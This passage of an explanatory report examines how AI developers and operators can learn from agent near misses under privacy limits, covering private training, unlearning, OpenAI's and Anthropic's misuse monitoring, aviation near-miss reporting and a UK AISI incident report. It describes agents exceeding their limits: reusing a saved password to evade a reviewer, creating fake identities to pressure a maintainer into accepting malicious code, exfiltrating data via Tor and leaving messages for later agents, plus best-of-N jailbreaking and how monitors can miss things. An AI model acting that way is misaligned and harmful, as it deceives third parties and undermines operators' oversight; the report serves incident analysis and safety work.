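| 100,000 | 1,000C / 100,000 = 0.01C | C |

Anthropic's set of real overeager actions had 52 examples, and at that size the noise is at least 19 times as long as the signal. With 100,000 examples, the signal can be 100 times as long as the noise.

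This comparison slightly understates what a model can learn from a small dataset, because the noise spreads over a million directions and very little of it points the same way as the signal. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with noise eight to nine times as long as the largest possible signal. With about 7,000 mathematics problems and a privacy limit of ε = 8, the model still achieved 85% to 90% of the improvement from ordinary reward training. On commonsense questions, where there was more to learn, it achieved 45%.

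The privacy limit in the main runs was loose. At ε = 8, an attacker's rate of correct detections can be almost 3,000 times their rate of false alarms. But on one mathematics test, increasing the noise to reach ε = 1 lowered the score by at most 1.2 percentage points.

On that same test, half of the improvement disappeared when the scorer also accepted correct answers in the wrong format. The model had partly learned to put its answer in a box, which earned it a reward on thousands of problems. Private imitation of full worked solutions taught it almost nothing about mathematics, but on the commonsense questions, private imitation of four-token answers worked as well as training with a reward. If the same holds for near misses, private training may work better for a reviewer that learns to answer "allow" or "withhold" than for an agent that learns a long sequence of actions.

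Adding unrelated examples reduces the noise in the average, but it dilutes a rare near miss by the same factor, so a larger dataset doesn't by itself make the near miss easier to learn. One example contributes at most C/n to the average, and the noise in that example's direction is typically mC/n. With a noise multiplier m of 1, the largest possible contribution equals the typical noise, whether n is 52 or 100,000.

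Repeating the training doesn't help either. Over 50 updates that all include the near miss, its contribution grows 50-fold, while the random noise partly cancels and grows only about sevenfold. But each update reveals a little more about the example, so the developer has to add about seven times as much noise to each one to keep the original guarantee, which makes the total noise equal to the near miss's contribution again.

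Twenty similar near misses would produce a signal 20 times as strong in the direction they share. If publishing customer data is a common mistake, a developer with many customers could use private training to teach its agents not to do it. The developer could not rely on this method to teach a lesson found only in the wholesale firm's upload. Less noise would preserve more of that lesson but weaken the privacy guarantee. A larger C would also preserve more of it, but would increase the noise along with the signal.

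It also matters what the guarantee covers. Zhao and colleagues protect each prompt rather than each customer. Jiang and colleagues protect only which of two responses a person preferred, and assume the responses themselves are public. They made this work on models with up to 32 billion parameters, and it is useful when the person's opinion is the secret. With a withheld upload, however, the secret is in the text, and everyone can guess which action the reviewer preferred.

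### Training where the data sits

In federated training, the developer sends the model to each firm. The firm trains it on its own near misses and returns only the changes to the weights, so no transcript leaves the wholesale firm's computers. The developer then averages the changes from all the firms.

The changes can still reveal the transcript. If the firm trains on one pair, DPO computes the update directly from the upload command and the safe alternative. An update to a million parameters takes up about 4 megabytes, which is more than enough room for the table's 2,140 rows of 60 characters, or 0.13 megabytes. Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that an attacker can reconstruct training images and text from shared gradients. Their examples involved small batches. Reconstruction is generally harder when an update combines many examples, but a firm with one serious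 near miss may have no others to combine it with.

Cryptography can limit the developer to seeing only the sum of many firms' updates. This protects each update in transit, but the finished model can still retain its content. Adding noise addresses that problem but brings back the difficulty with rare cases. The firm also has to keep the transcript until the next training round, which might be weeks longer than it otherwise would.

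### Removing content after training

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The most reliable way is to retrain from a copy of the model saved before the training, leaving out the unwanted record. This requires all the other records, so a firm that deletes each near miss after use can't do it.

Faster methods adjust a trained model's weights so that it no longer produces the content. Most of them need an example of what to remove. A firm that has already deleted the upload command has no example to supply, and keeping a copy for this purpose would mean retaining the content it wanted to delete.

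Suppressed content can also often be recovered. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger used several methods to remove facts from models, then recovered 88% of the models' original accuracy. They also found that tests on facts added in a short final stage of training can make unlearning look more reliable than it is for facts learned earlier. The firm's model would learn a near miss late in training, so the recoverable share may be lower than 88%.

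Two other findings are consistent with this. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) concludes that DPO spreads many small changes across a network and leaves harmful abilities "merely thinly masked", so a small disturbance could bring them back. Further training also doesn't reliably remove what a model has memorised. Pappu's team took a model that had memorised 319 ordinary lines of code and applied reinforcement learning that didn't include those lines. The model still reproduced 43% to 47% of them.

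Leaving content out from the start seems to work better than adding safeguards later. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats from a model's original training data. The model withstood more than ten times as much effort to restore the knowledge as models that relied on later safeguards.

If the firm wants to train on real near misses, it can store what the agent learns in an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the frozen original model. Zhao's team trained their model this way. Deleting every copy of the adapter removes everything the agent learned from the near misses, and the firm doesn't need the old transcripts to do it. However, deleting an adapter to remove one customer's data also removes the other lessons in it. The firm could limit this loss by training a separate adapter for each small group of records, but with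 so few records in each, the agent would probably learn less and retain more of the records' content.

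## OpenAI and Anthropic: safety signals without access to customer content

To train on a real near miss, a developer has to keep its content at least temporarily, which zero data retention (ZDR) normally rules out. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both concluded that ZDR also hid some serious misuse. They disagreed about the remedy at first but ended up with similar designs, in which software scans records that the customer controls and the provider receives only a short signal.

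### From a 30-day rule to customer-held records

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all prompts and responses for its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the rule affected only organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), which had to switch retention on before they could use the models. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has flagged the content or must keep it by law. It can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*.

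Many businesses and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to use Fable 5 on these terms. The foundation would have had to expose its private test questions to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow".

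In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026), OpenAI instead promised to keep offering ZDR and previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP), a system that looks for misuse across related requests without showing them to OpenAI's staff. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets customers keep the retained data in their own cloud accounts. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR.

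OpenAI began rolling out PSP in September, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (*OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*, 2026). OpenAI's developer documentation now refers readers to the technical white paper that OpenAI had promised for that month. EFS entered public beta on 23 November. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that it still requires 30 days of retention. For customers without EFS, Anthropic normally stores the data itself. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the 30-day rule to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as well. It also extends the temporary ZDR offer to Fable 5.2, though Anthropic can withdraw that offer.

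### Why keep anything at all

Anthropic argues for retention on the grounds that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. If each variation has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The filter would stop about 297 of them, but if it checked each request separately and kept no record, nobody would notice that the blocked requests were part of the same attack.

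A provider could often catch this attack by counting blocked requests for each account, without keeping any text. But Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example in which a count wouldn't help. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. Neither question would necessarily trigger a filter, so there might be no blocked requests to count. Software has to compare the two conversations, which it can do only if the provider has kept something from the first.

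This is a good argument for keeping some record, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has to hold it or that it has to be kept for 30 days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argues only for "a meaningful period of time". Whatever the limit, an attacker could wait until the first conversation had expired before starting the second. A short record derived from the first conversation could be kept for longer and help detect such an attack, provided that someone knew in advance what to write down.

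Customers were mostly concerned about who would hold and read the data. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, businesses generally accepted the security argument, but before letting Anthropic store sensitive material, they would have to notify their own customers, update contracts and meet internal storage rules. Some must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents, non-public information or drug-safety reports. Their own staff, unlike Anthropic's, already have the training and clearance to review such material. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* adds that storage by the provider is awkward to approve under the GDPR and the rules for health and financial records.

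### What happens to a flagged event

Suppose the wholesale firm's reviewer denies its agent access to the billing database on Monday. The agent has seen the database password, "Heron-2026", in the customer table and saves it in a notes file. On Wednesday a new session reads the notes and tries to log in with it, and the reviewer stops it again. Saving a note and logging in to a database are both ordinary actions, so the problem becomes clear only when someone compares the two sessions.

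With EFS, Anthropic transfers an encrypted record of each request to the customer's own storage and promptly deletes its temporary copies. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports that these records can include Claude's reasoning as well as the prompts and responses. The customer holds the keys, but monitoring software has access to scan the records. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the cloud provider runs this software on Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud.

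If the software connects Monday's session with Wednesday's, it creates a Safety Case. In *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi says it contains a harm category, the case's status and the IDs of the flagged transcripts, but none of their text. The firm's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot open the content.

The IDs are useful only if the team can open the transcripts. Exame reports that the stored records are in a protected format that the customer's staff cannot read directly, so the team presumably needs a separate tool or the firm's own logs. Without either, the team would know which conversation to investigate but not what the agent had done.

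With PSP, the content stays in the firm's storage, or on OpenAI's servers under a key the firm controls. OpenAI's software analyses the content, then discards it and keeps only a narrowly defined signal, as OpenAI's *pacing our model development* describes. OpenAI sees a category and a severity, and can take enforcement action based on them. The firm gets the full alert. If it thinks the flag is wrong, it can investigate in its own systems and choose what to show OpenAI. In August, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that OpenAI had said nothing else about how it would handle false positives.

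Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), said the August dispute was over who holds the evidence. Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor the alert. With EFS, Anthropic has largely moved to OpenAI's position.

Sending the details to the customer makes sense when someone has stolen the customer's access key, because the customer is the victim and can cancel the key. It works badly when the customer is the attacker, because they learn which conversations attracted attention. Both companies limit their programmes to eligible customers and also receive an alert, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

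OpenAI can also withdraw the promise that its staff won't see the content. After written notice, it can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer. It may then apply Private Retention, where people still cannot review the content unless the law requires it, or Safety Retention, which OpenAI can impose if reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

| Arrangement | Where prompts and responses are stored | Can the provider's staff read flagged content? |
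|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, standard 30-day rule | With Anthropic or a cloud partner | Yes, approved reviewers can |
| Anthropic, EFS with customer storage | In the customer's cloud account | No |
| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | In the customer's storage | Only if the customer shares it |
| OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | With OpenAI, encrypted | Only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if its classifiers flag the content | Yes |

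OpenAI could respond to a serious signal by moving the customer to Safety Retention, so a signal can still lead to human review. That would help with later events but would not recover content that OpenAI had already discarded.

### What zero data retention leaves out

All of OpenAI's arrangements have an exception for apparent child sexual abuse material, which US law requires providers to report. OpenAI scans images and files when customers submit them, and if its classifier detects possible abuse material, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review and reporting, even with ZDR. A person can then look at the image to check whether the classifier was right. However, this means someone at OpenAI will sometimes see a harmless private picture, such as a clinical photograph from a children's hospital.

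Other exceptions are more routine. OpenAI's servers may keep encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours so that they can process repeated prompts faster. A response prepared in the background stays on disk for about 10 minutes. If an agent sends data to an outside tool, the tool's owner decides how long to keep it.

ZDR also doesn't cover every product. OpenAI's services for hosted agents, stored files and stored conversations are ineligible. According to the EFS documentation, EFS on Anthropic's own platform covers requests to the basic messaging service but not uploaded files, batch results or Claude Managed Agents sessions. A firm that ran its agent on its own computers could use either system, but a provider hosting the agent might store the agent's withheld actions in the ordinary way.

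### How a customer could check the software

In both designs, the customer has to trust that the monitoring software passes on only the signal. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that "our employees can't see it" is a weaker promise than "our systems can't see it", because software has to decrypt the data to scan it. A customer who controls the key can revoke the software's access, but can't use the key to see what the software does with the text while it has access. As of early September, neither company had published an independent audit.

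Confidential computing could provide better evidence. Whoever runs an ordinary server can usually read the memory of the programs on it. A processor built for confidential computing runs a program in an isolated area and encrypts its memory, so even the server's owner can't read it. A procedure called remote attestation then lets the customer check which program is running there:

1. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads.
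2. The processor signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer built in.
3. The customer's key server checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program the customer approved.
4. If both are correct, the key server releases the key that decrypts the data.

If OpenAI added a line that copied every prompt to another server, the hash would change and the program would never get the key. But attestation shows only that the approved program is running. If that program had a bug that put customer text into the alerts, it would still pass the check, so someone has to read the code and reread it whenever it changes.

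In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team working on this, argues for using these techniques to run safety checks without routine human access. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incident response among the difficulties. OpenAI is also testing Private Inference, which uses confidential computing to hide prompts and responses from the company even while a model processes them. The test began in November with a small group of customers. The August and September announcements of PSP and EFS describe who may access the data but don't mention attestation.

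Keeping the signal short limits the harm if the software is faulty or malicious. For example, a signal with 16 categories and 4 severity levels would have 64 possible values and could carry at most 6 bits. Leaking a random 40-bit password would take at least seven such signals, ignoring any information encoded in their timing, while a single free-text explanation could contain the whole password.

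### What category and severity can teach

A provider can attach a label to a conversation before discarding it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic has Claude do this. After each response, software adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. This takes little extra compute because the results of processing the conversation are still in memory. Claude records whether the request may have been harmful, the kind of harm, a priority for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence explanation. On Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%.

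Suppose a provider kept only the category and severity of such flags, without knowing what anyone had written. A customer with 2,000 harmless conversations a month would produce about 20 false flags, usually between 11 and 29. If a thief used the customer's access key for 60 harmful conversations, those would add about 47 flags. An alarm set at 35 flags would easily catch this and would go off by chance in fewer than 2 months out of 1,000.

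However, the provider would have to count flags separately for each customer. A million harmless conversations from all customers would produce about 10,000 false flags, and that number would often vary by 100 from month to month, so nobody would notice 47 more. The signal therefore has to stay linked to the customer's identity, even though it contains no content.

An alarm also can't tell the provider whether the flags are correct. If the firm hired security testers to attack its own systems, their conversations could set off the same alarm as the thief's. Gradual changes are harder still to interpret. If p is the share of conversations that are harmful, then

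share flagged = 0.78p + 0.01(1 − p)

The method flags 1% of conversations when none are harmful and 1.077% when one in 1,000 is. But the flagged share could also reach 1.077% without any misuse if the false positive rate rose slightly, perhaps because customers had started using the model for a new kind of work. Somebody has to read some of the conversations to tell which explanation is right.

Severity doesn't show whether the harmful action ran, either. Zhang and colleagues' assessment includes whether Claude refused, so a provider could count refused requests separately from those Claude carried out. The signal in OpenAI's preview has only a category and a severity, so "unauthorised access, high" could mean a login that the firm's reviewer stopped or one that succeeded.

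The signal also leaves out the cause, and different causes could produce the same category and severity. The wholesale firm's agent might have saved the password because it was trying too hard to finish its task, in which case the firm would respond with better training or a stricter rule. If the agent was following instructions hidden in a web page, the firm would add a filter for hostile text. If an employee had told it to break in, the firm would talk to the employee.

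Zhang and colleagues report that the flags uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed and helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. Presumably somebody examined at least some of the flagged conversations to make those improvements. With EFS or PSP, the provider would need the customer's help to examine them.

Customers' reports to Anthropic could supply some of the missing information. If customers confirmed 30 of 300 cases about stolen credentials and 15 of 20 about biological weapons, Anthropic could make the flag for stolen credentials less sensitive and leave the other unchanged. It still wouldn't know what the 270 mistaken cases had in common. Busy security teams might also mark cases as false alarms because that may be the quickest way to close them.

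### Who shares content on appeal

OpenAI can learn more when a customer shares content to contest a flag, but the customers who do this are not typical of those flagged. Suppose OpenAI flags 100 customers, of whom 60 are flagged wrongly, 10 are victims of stolen keys, and 30 are deliberately misusing the model. Half of the wrongly flagged customers and half of the victims share their content, but none of the deliberate misusers do.

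| Flagged customers | Actual number | Number who share content |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged | 60 | 30 |
| Victims of stolen keys | 10 | 5 |
| Deliberate misusers | 30 | 0 |

OpenAI would receive 35 cases, 86% of them false positives, although the true share is 60%. Adjusting its classifier to fit these cases would make the classifier too lenient. OpenAI would also have no examples of deliberate misuse, the behaviour it most wants to recognise.

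Appeals would also miss some wrongly flagged groups, as opted-in coding sessions may. Law firms and hospitals may be unable to share confidential documents that would clear them, so the classifier could keep making the same mistakes about legal and medical work. A customer whose flag had no consequences has little reason to appeal. Appeals, like denials, also reveal no false negatives.

Asking for a verdict on every case, as Anthropic does, avoids some of this bias. A law firm can report "false alarm" without sharing the document, but the provider then gets a label without the text that would explain it. Someone deliberately misusing the system can also report "false alarm", and the provider can't verify the report.

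### Monitoring is not training

Both companies allow software to monitor business data even when they don't allow themselves to train on it. Since 1 March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on data from its developer platform unless the customer explicitly opted in. Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will.

The June rule was less strict than EFS about safety classifiers. In its launch announcement, quoted in lebovic's Hacker News discussion *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, Anthropic promised not to use the retained data to train new Claude models "or for any non-safety-related purpose". That wording doesn't clearly rule out training a classifier to detect misuse. EFS does rule this out, as Help Net Security reports that the data isn't used to train models or classifiers. Anthropic can therefore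 use a customer's near miss to warn that customer, but can't use it to train the classifiers that warn other customers.

A provider can still learn from safety signals under a ban on training. For example, Anthropic could change the alarm threshold after seeing how many cases customers confirmed, without changing any model's weights. It could also keep the signals longer than the conversations and use them to choose which kinds of misuse to invent training cases for, though it would have to guess the details.

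The wholesale firm can learn more from the event than the provider can, because it has the content and needs nobody's permission to study its own agent's mistakes. It could find out why the agent saved the password, write a rule against it and change how it stores passwords. But it would need to keep its own readable log. Gogia cautions that PSP doesn't provide a forensic record for the customer, and the protected EFS records may not either. A firm that chose ZDR to avoid extra copies of its data may therefore have to keep one itself, and any statutory logging duties would still apply. The firm would also see only its own near misses, while the provider would see signals from thousands of firms without seeing their content.

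## Near-miss reporting in aviation and in frontier AI

A company that sees only its own near misses can repeat a mistake that another company has already survived. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, an incident at United Airlines in October 1974 foreshadowed the crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, which killed all 92 people on board. United had shared the warning only within the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary scheme in May 1975 to collect such warnings from across the industry. NASA took over in April 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since.

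*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares incident reporting in nine US industries and treats the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) as the model for voluntary schemes. Wei and Heim attribute part of its success to the fact that NASA runs it, because NASA doesn't regulate airlines and so can't punish the people who report.

### One report, from the online form to its destruction

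In 2023, the charts that pilots and controllers used showed aircraft circling in different directions as they waited near Gipper, a radio beacon. Suppose a pilot follows one chart while the controller expects a turn the other way, and nobody is hurt. If the pilot reports this to ASRS, the report goes through these steps:

1. The pilot fills in a form, almost always online. The top part, called the identification strip, holds the pilot's name and address. The rest describes what happened.
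2. Two analysts read the report within five working days and give it a broad category, which NASA keeps for every report. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If they see a hazard, they can send an alert without names to whoever is able to fix it.
3. The analysts combine reports about the same event and choose which ones need a full analysis. During that analysis, they code the report using a fixed set of categories and may phone the pilot to clear up anything it left out.
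4. After the analysis, NASA returns the strip to the pilot as proof of the report and removes the name, address and time stamp from its own records.
5. After a final check of the coding, the version without names goes into a public database.
6. NASA destroys the original, including electronic copies.

In the real case, NASA sent a notice, and an FAA office confirmed that the charts disagreed and said they should be corrected by 5 October 2023. To fix them, the FAA needed to know the beacon, the charts and the direction of the turn, but it didn't need a pilot's name.

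NASA can't order anyone to make a change. By the end of 2023 it had sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all, according to its newsletter, *CALLBACK*.

Filing a report can also protect the pilot from punishment. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent and the FAA has found no other violation by that pilot in the previous five years. The pilot must also prove that they sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal a lack of competence.

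The returned strip is the pilot's proof of having filed the report. Once NASA has sent it back, the pilot holds the only record that connects their name to the report.

### What 10,000 reports a month can't show

ASRS reports can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. NASA gives the example of altitude deviations, in which an aircraft strays from its assigned height. ASRS receives several thousand reports of these a year, which could be more than half of all cases or only a small fraction.

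Comparisons between places are just as unreliable. Suppose area A has 100 near collisions and pilots report 60% of them, while area B has 200 and pilots report 20%. NASA would receive 60 reports from A and 40 from B, so A would look worse although B had twice as many near collisions.

Trends in report counts are also hard to interpret. Reports fell by 39% from 2019 to 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the drop is weak evidence about the safety of each flight. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the same ambiguity in AI, where a rising number of incidents could mean that systems have become more harmful or that more people use them. It recommends estimating exposure and harm separately.

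NASA also doesn't verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. An analyst can phone the pilot only until NASA removes the pilot's name from the record. If a researcher later wants to know how long the pilot had been awake, and that isn't in the record, nobody can ask the pilot.

ASRS limits this loss by asking questions before deleting anything. Before destroying the transcript, the wholesale firm could likewise note that its agent had confused two files.

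### Control incidents and control near misses

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with highly capable AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* is mainly for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little supervision, though companies that deploy such agents can use it too. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI.

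National Law Review defines a control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task, or the operator's means of human oversight. It defines a control near miss as an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take the action. If an agent obeys hidden instructions in a web page, the document treats its action as instructed, so it isn't a control incident.

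The wholesale firm's stopped upload would probably count as a control near miss. The analyst asked the agent to share a sales summary with managers, and publishing customers' debts goes far beyond that. But if the agent had been following instructions hidden in a file, the same command would fall outside the definition. The firm couldn't tell the two cases apart from its structured fields, because they don't record what prompted the upload.

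In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga calls the exclusion of attacker-caused actions a blind spot. The exclusion makes sense for finding causes, since a hostile web page and an overeager agent need different fixes. At a workshop in May, NIST had also proposed a separate category for attacks on AI systems. But the customers in the leaked table would be harmed equally either way, so a firm that counted only control near misses would underestimate its risk.

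### Advice to keep rejected actions

Under the practices, operators should preserve rejected actions and tool calls as far as an investigation needs them. They should also preserve model weights, intermediate versions of the model, the test environment, and protected logs from which investigators can reconstruct the agent's actions and reasoning.

The practices suggest replaying an incident before restarting the agent, to check that the new controls would have caught it. This is one reason to keep so much, since a firm can't replay an incident from only a category or a count. If the wholesale firm had deleted its transcript, it could test an improved reviewer only on an invented version of the upload.

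Under the practices, recovery from an incident during a model's training should also neither reinforce the behaviour that led to it nor make future misbehaviour harder to detect. Baker and colleagues found the second risk when they penalised a model's written reasoning. An operator that trains on a near miss should therefore check afterward whether its monitors still work.

National Law Review recommends that companies reconcile this advice with their retention schedules and data minimisation duties before an incident. The qualification "as far as an investigation needs them" doesn't settle how long to keep a denial that nobody has investigated yet.

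NIST plans to examine how logging should change for AI, which could lead to an update of SP 800-92, its guide to managing logs. It may also update SP 800-150, its guide to sharing information about cyber threats, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. MeriTalk reports that participants at the May workshop asked for common report formats and pointed out the conflict between preserving prompts for investigators and protecting the sensitive information in them. NIST has set no deadlines for this work.

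The October practices call for operators to share control incidents and near misses voluntarily with a centre at NIST and another at the NSA, after making any reports the law requires. A report should describe and explain the unsanctioned action as well as list the systems the agent compromised. Operators should also notify any organisation whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, and share timelines and transcripts with its response team. According to The Vanguard USA, the last practice also calls for telling the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

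A voluntary report could have unintended legal consequences for the operator. NIST's workshop slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), warn against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a duty to report. If telling another company about a near miss set a legal deadline for reporting it, many companies would probably stay quiet.

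### Ten test runs at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published a detailed account of one such event. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs in which agents built on seven models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge in a simulated network. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

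In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

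Whether this was a near miss depends on the definition. Wei and Heim define a near miss by its effects, as an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Under the US practices it would probably be a full control incident, because the agents had already acted outside the limits of the task. The maintainer acted as a reviewer without having agreed to do so.

Most of what another testing organisation could use from AISI's account fits in a few lines:

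| What AISI disclosed | What another tester could do |
|---|---|
| The agents needed the internet only to download tools but could reach all of it | Allow only the necessary download sites |
| Some prompts wrongly implied that the task had no solution within its limits | Check that every task has a permitted solution |
| Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone | State the limits |
| General security monitoring found the activity after the fact | Monitor each run live and block actions that exceed its limits |
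| One agent left messages and reusable accounts that later agents found | Search for leftovers between runs |

None of these lines identifies a person or would help an attacker much, but a record containing only "unauthorised access, high" would omit them all.

The causes also need explaining. A reader who saw only the second line might expect better prompts to fix the problem, but AISI says some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists the balance between fixed categories and open-ended description as an unsolved question. ASRS uses both, and AISI's case suggests that AI reports should too.

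Other testers don't need the maintainer's name, the agent's messages or the malicious code. AISI's public post leaves out the names of the maintainer and the project. GitHub, which hosted the project, needed more details because it had to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI could help other projects find exact copies of the malicious files by giving them the files' hashes.

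AISI still doesn't know when the agent realised it was acting on real people, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. The answer affects the remedy, because an agent that thought everything was simulated may need a clearer description of its environment, while one that knowingly deceived a real person has a more serious problem. A short record couldn't settle this, because the evidence is in the full transcripts. AISI is arranging an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

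Of the 10 runs, nine were among the 43 that used Mythos 5 (21%), and one was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference between the models looks large but is hard to interpret because the runs weren't independent. Later agents found and used what an earlier one had left, and most of the 19 actions came from one sustained line of activity. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* also warns against reading 10 in 122 as a failure rate for commercial products, because AISI had deliberately removed some of their safeguards.

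### Who would report, and who would be protected

In aviation, the person who made the mistake often writes the report. An AI agent can write one too, but its explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong. Under the October practices, investigators should verify key facts with humans and cross-check them with models from a different family. An investigator who has preserved the model and its inputs can also run the agent again, which is the closest equivalent to asking the pilot follow-up questions, but the agent may behave differently the second time.

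Logs partly make up for this, because a complete log contains the exact command the agent proposed, whereas a pilot may misremember an altitude. But each organisation may have only part of the record. The Mitiga co-founder points out that a developer can see what its agent said and which tools it called, but only the company receiving those calls can see what they did. The article therefore recommends that companies using agents publish their own near misses.

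Late notification can also leave the affected company with no logs of the breach to examine. OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm one that affected three companies. A victim that kept its logs for 90 days would have had six days left to examine the earliest logs of the breach in the first case, and would already have lost them in the second.

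The protection that ASRS offers is hard to copy. It hides one person among hundreds of thousands of pilots and spares that person a penalty. A handful of developers have the most to report about frontier agents, so even an anonymous record could reveal its source by describing the model or the test. Developers also worry about competitors and lawsuits, and an FAA-style waiver would address neither concern. National Law Review notes that the October practices do not cover legal privilege, the protection that keeps some documents out of court.

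Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies may deliberately keep fewer records if they expect opponents to use them in court. They also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from legal discovery. An AI developer that kept fewer records to limit its legal risk could describe this as data minimisation, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the developer was trying to protect its customers or avoid liability.

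Separating learning from punishment may help. *Beyond Training (2026)* argues that unless a separate body investigates, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them. In September 2026, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging AI risks but have no regulatory powers. The board would be more like the one that investigates US air crashes than like ASRS, and it would probably see few near misses.

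Even a close copy of ASRS can fail. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for US railroads, but only 23 of about 800 companies had joined by 2022, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because developers have been reluctant to share technical details. They also note that the FAA runs another of its reporting programmes in partnership with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

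### Comparing reports without names

Removing identities can make it harder to tell whether two reports describe the same problem. In 2026, several customers of Irregular, a company that builds AI security tests, disclosed that agents had reached real systems during testing. Irregular later traced these incidents to a single fault in one test scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. If the customers had filed reports that named neither Irregular nor the scenario, an analyst might have counted the incidents as independent failures.

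ASRS avoids much of this by combining reports while analysts still have the originals. An AI scheme could do the same if one trusted organisation received the details first, or if every test had an identifier that several companies could quote. Inconsistent forms would undo some of the benefit. Wei and Heim cite US cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicate.

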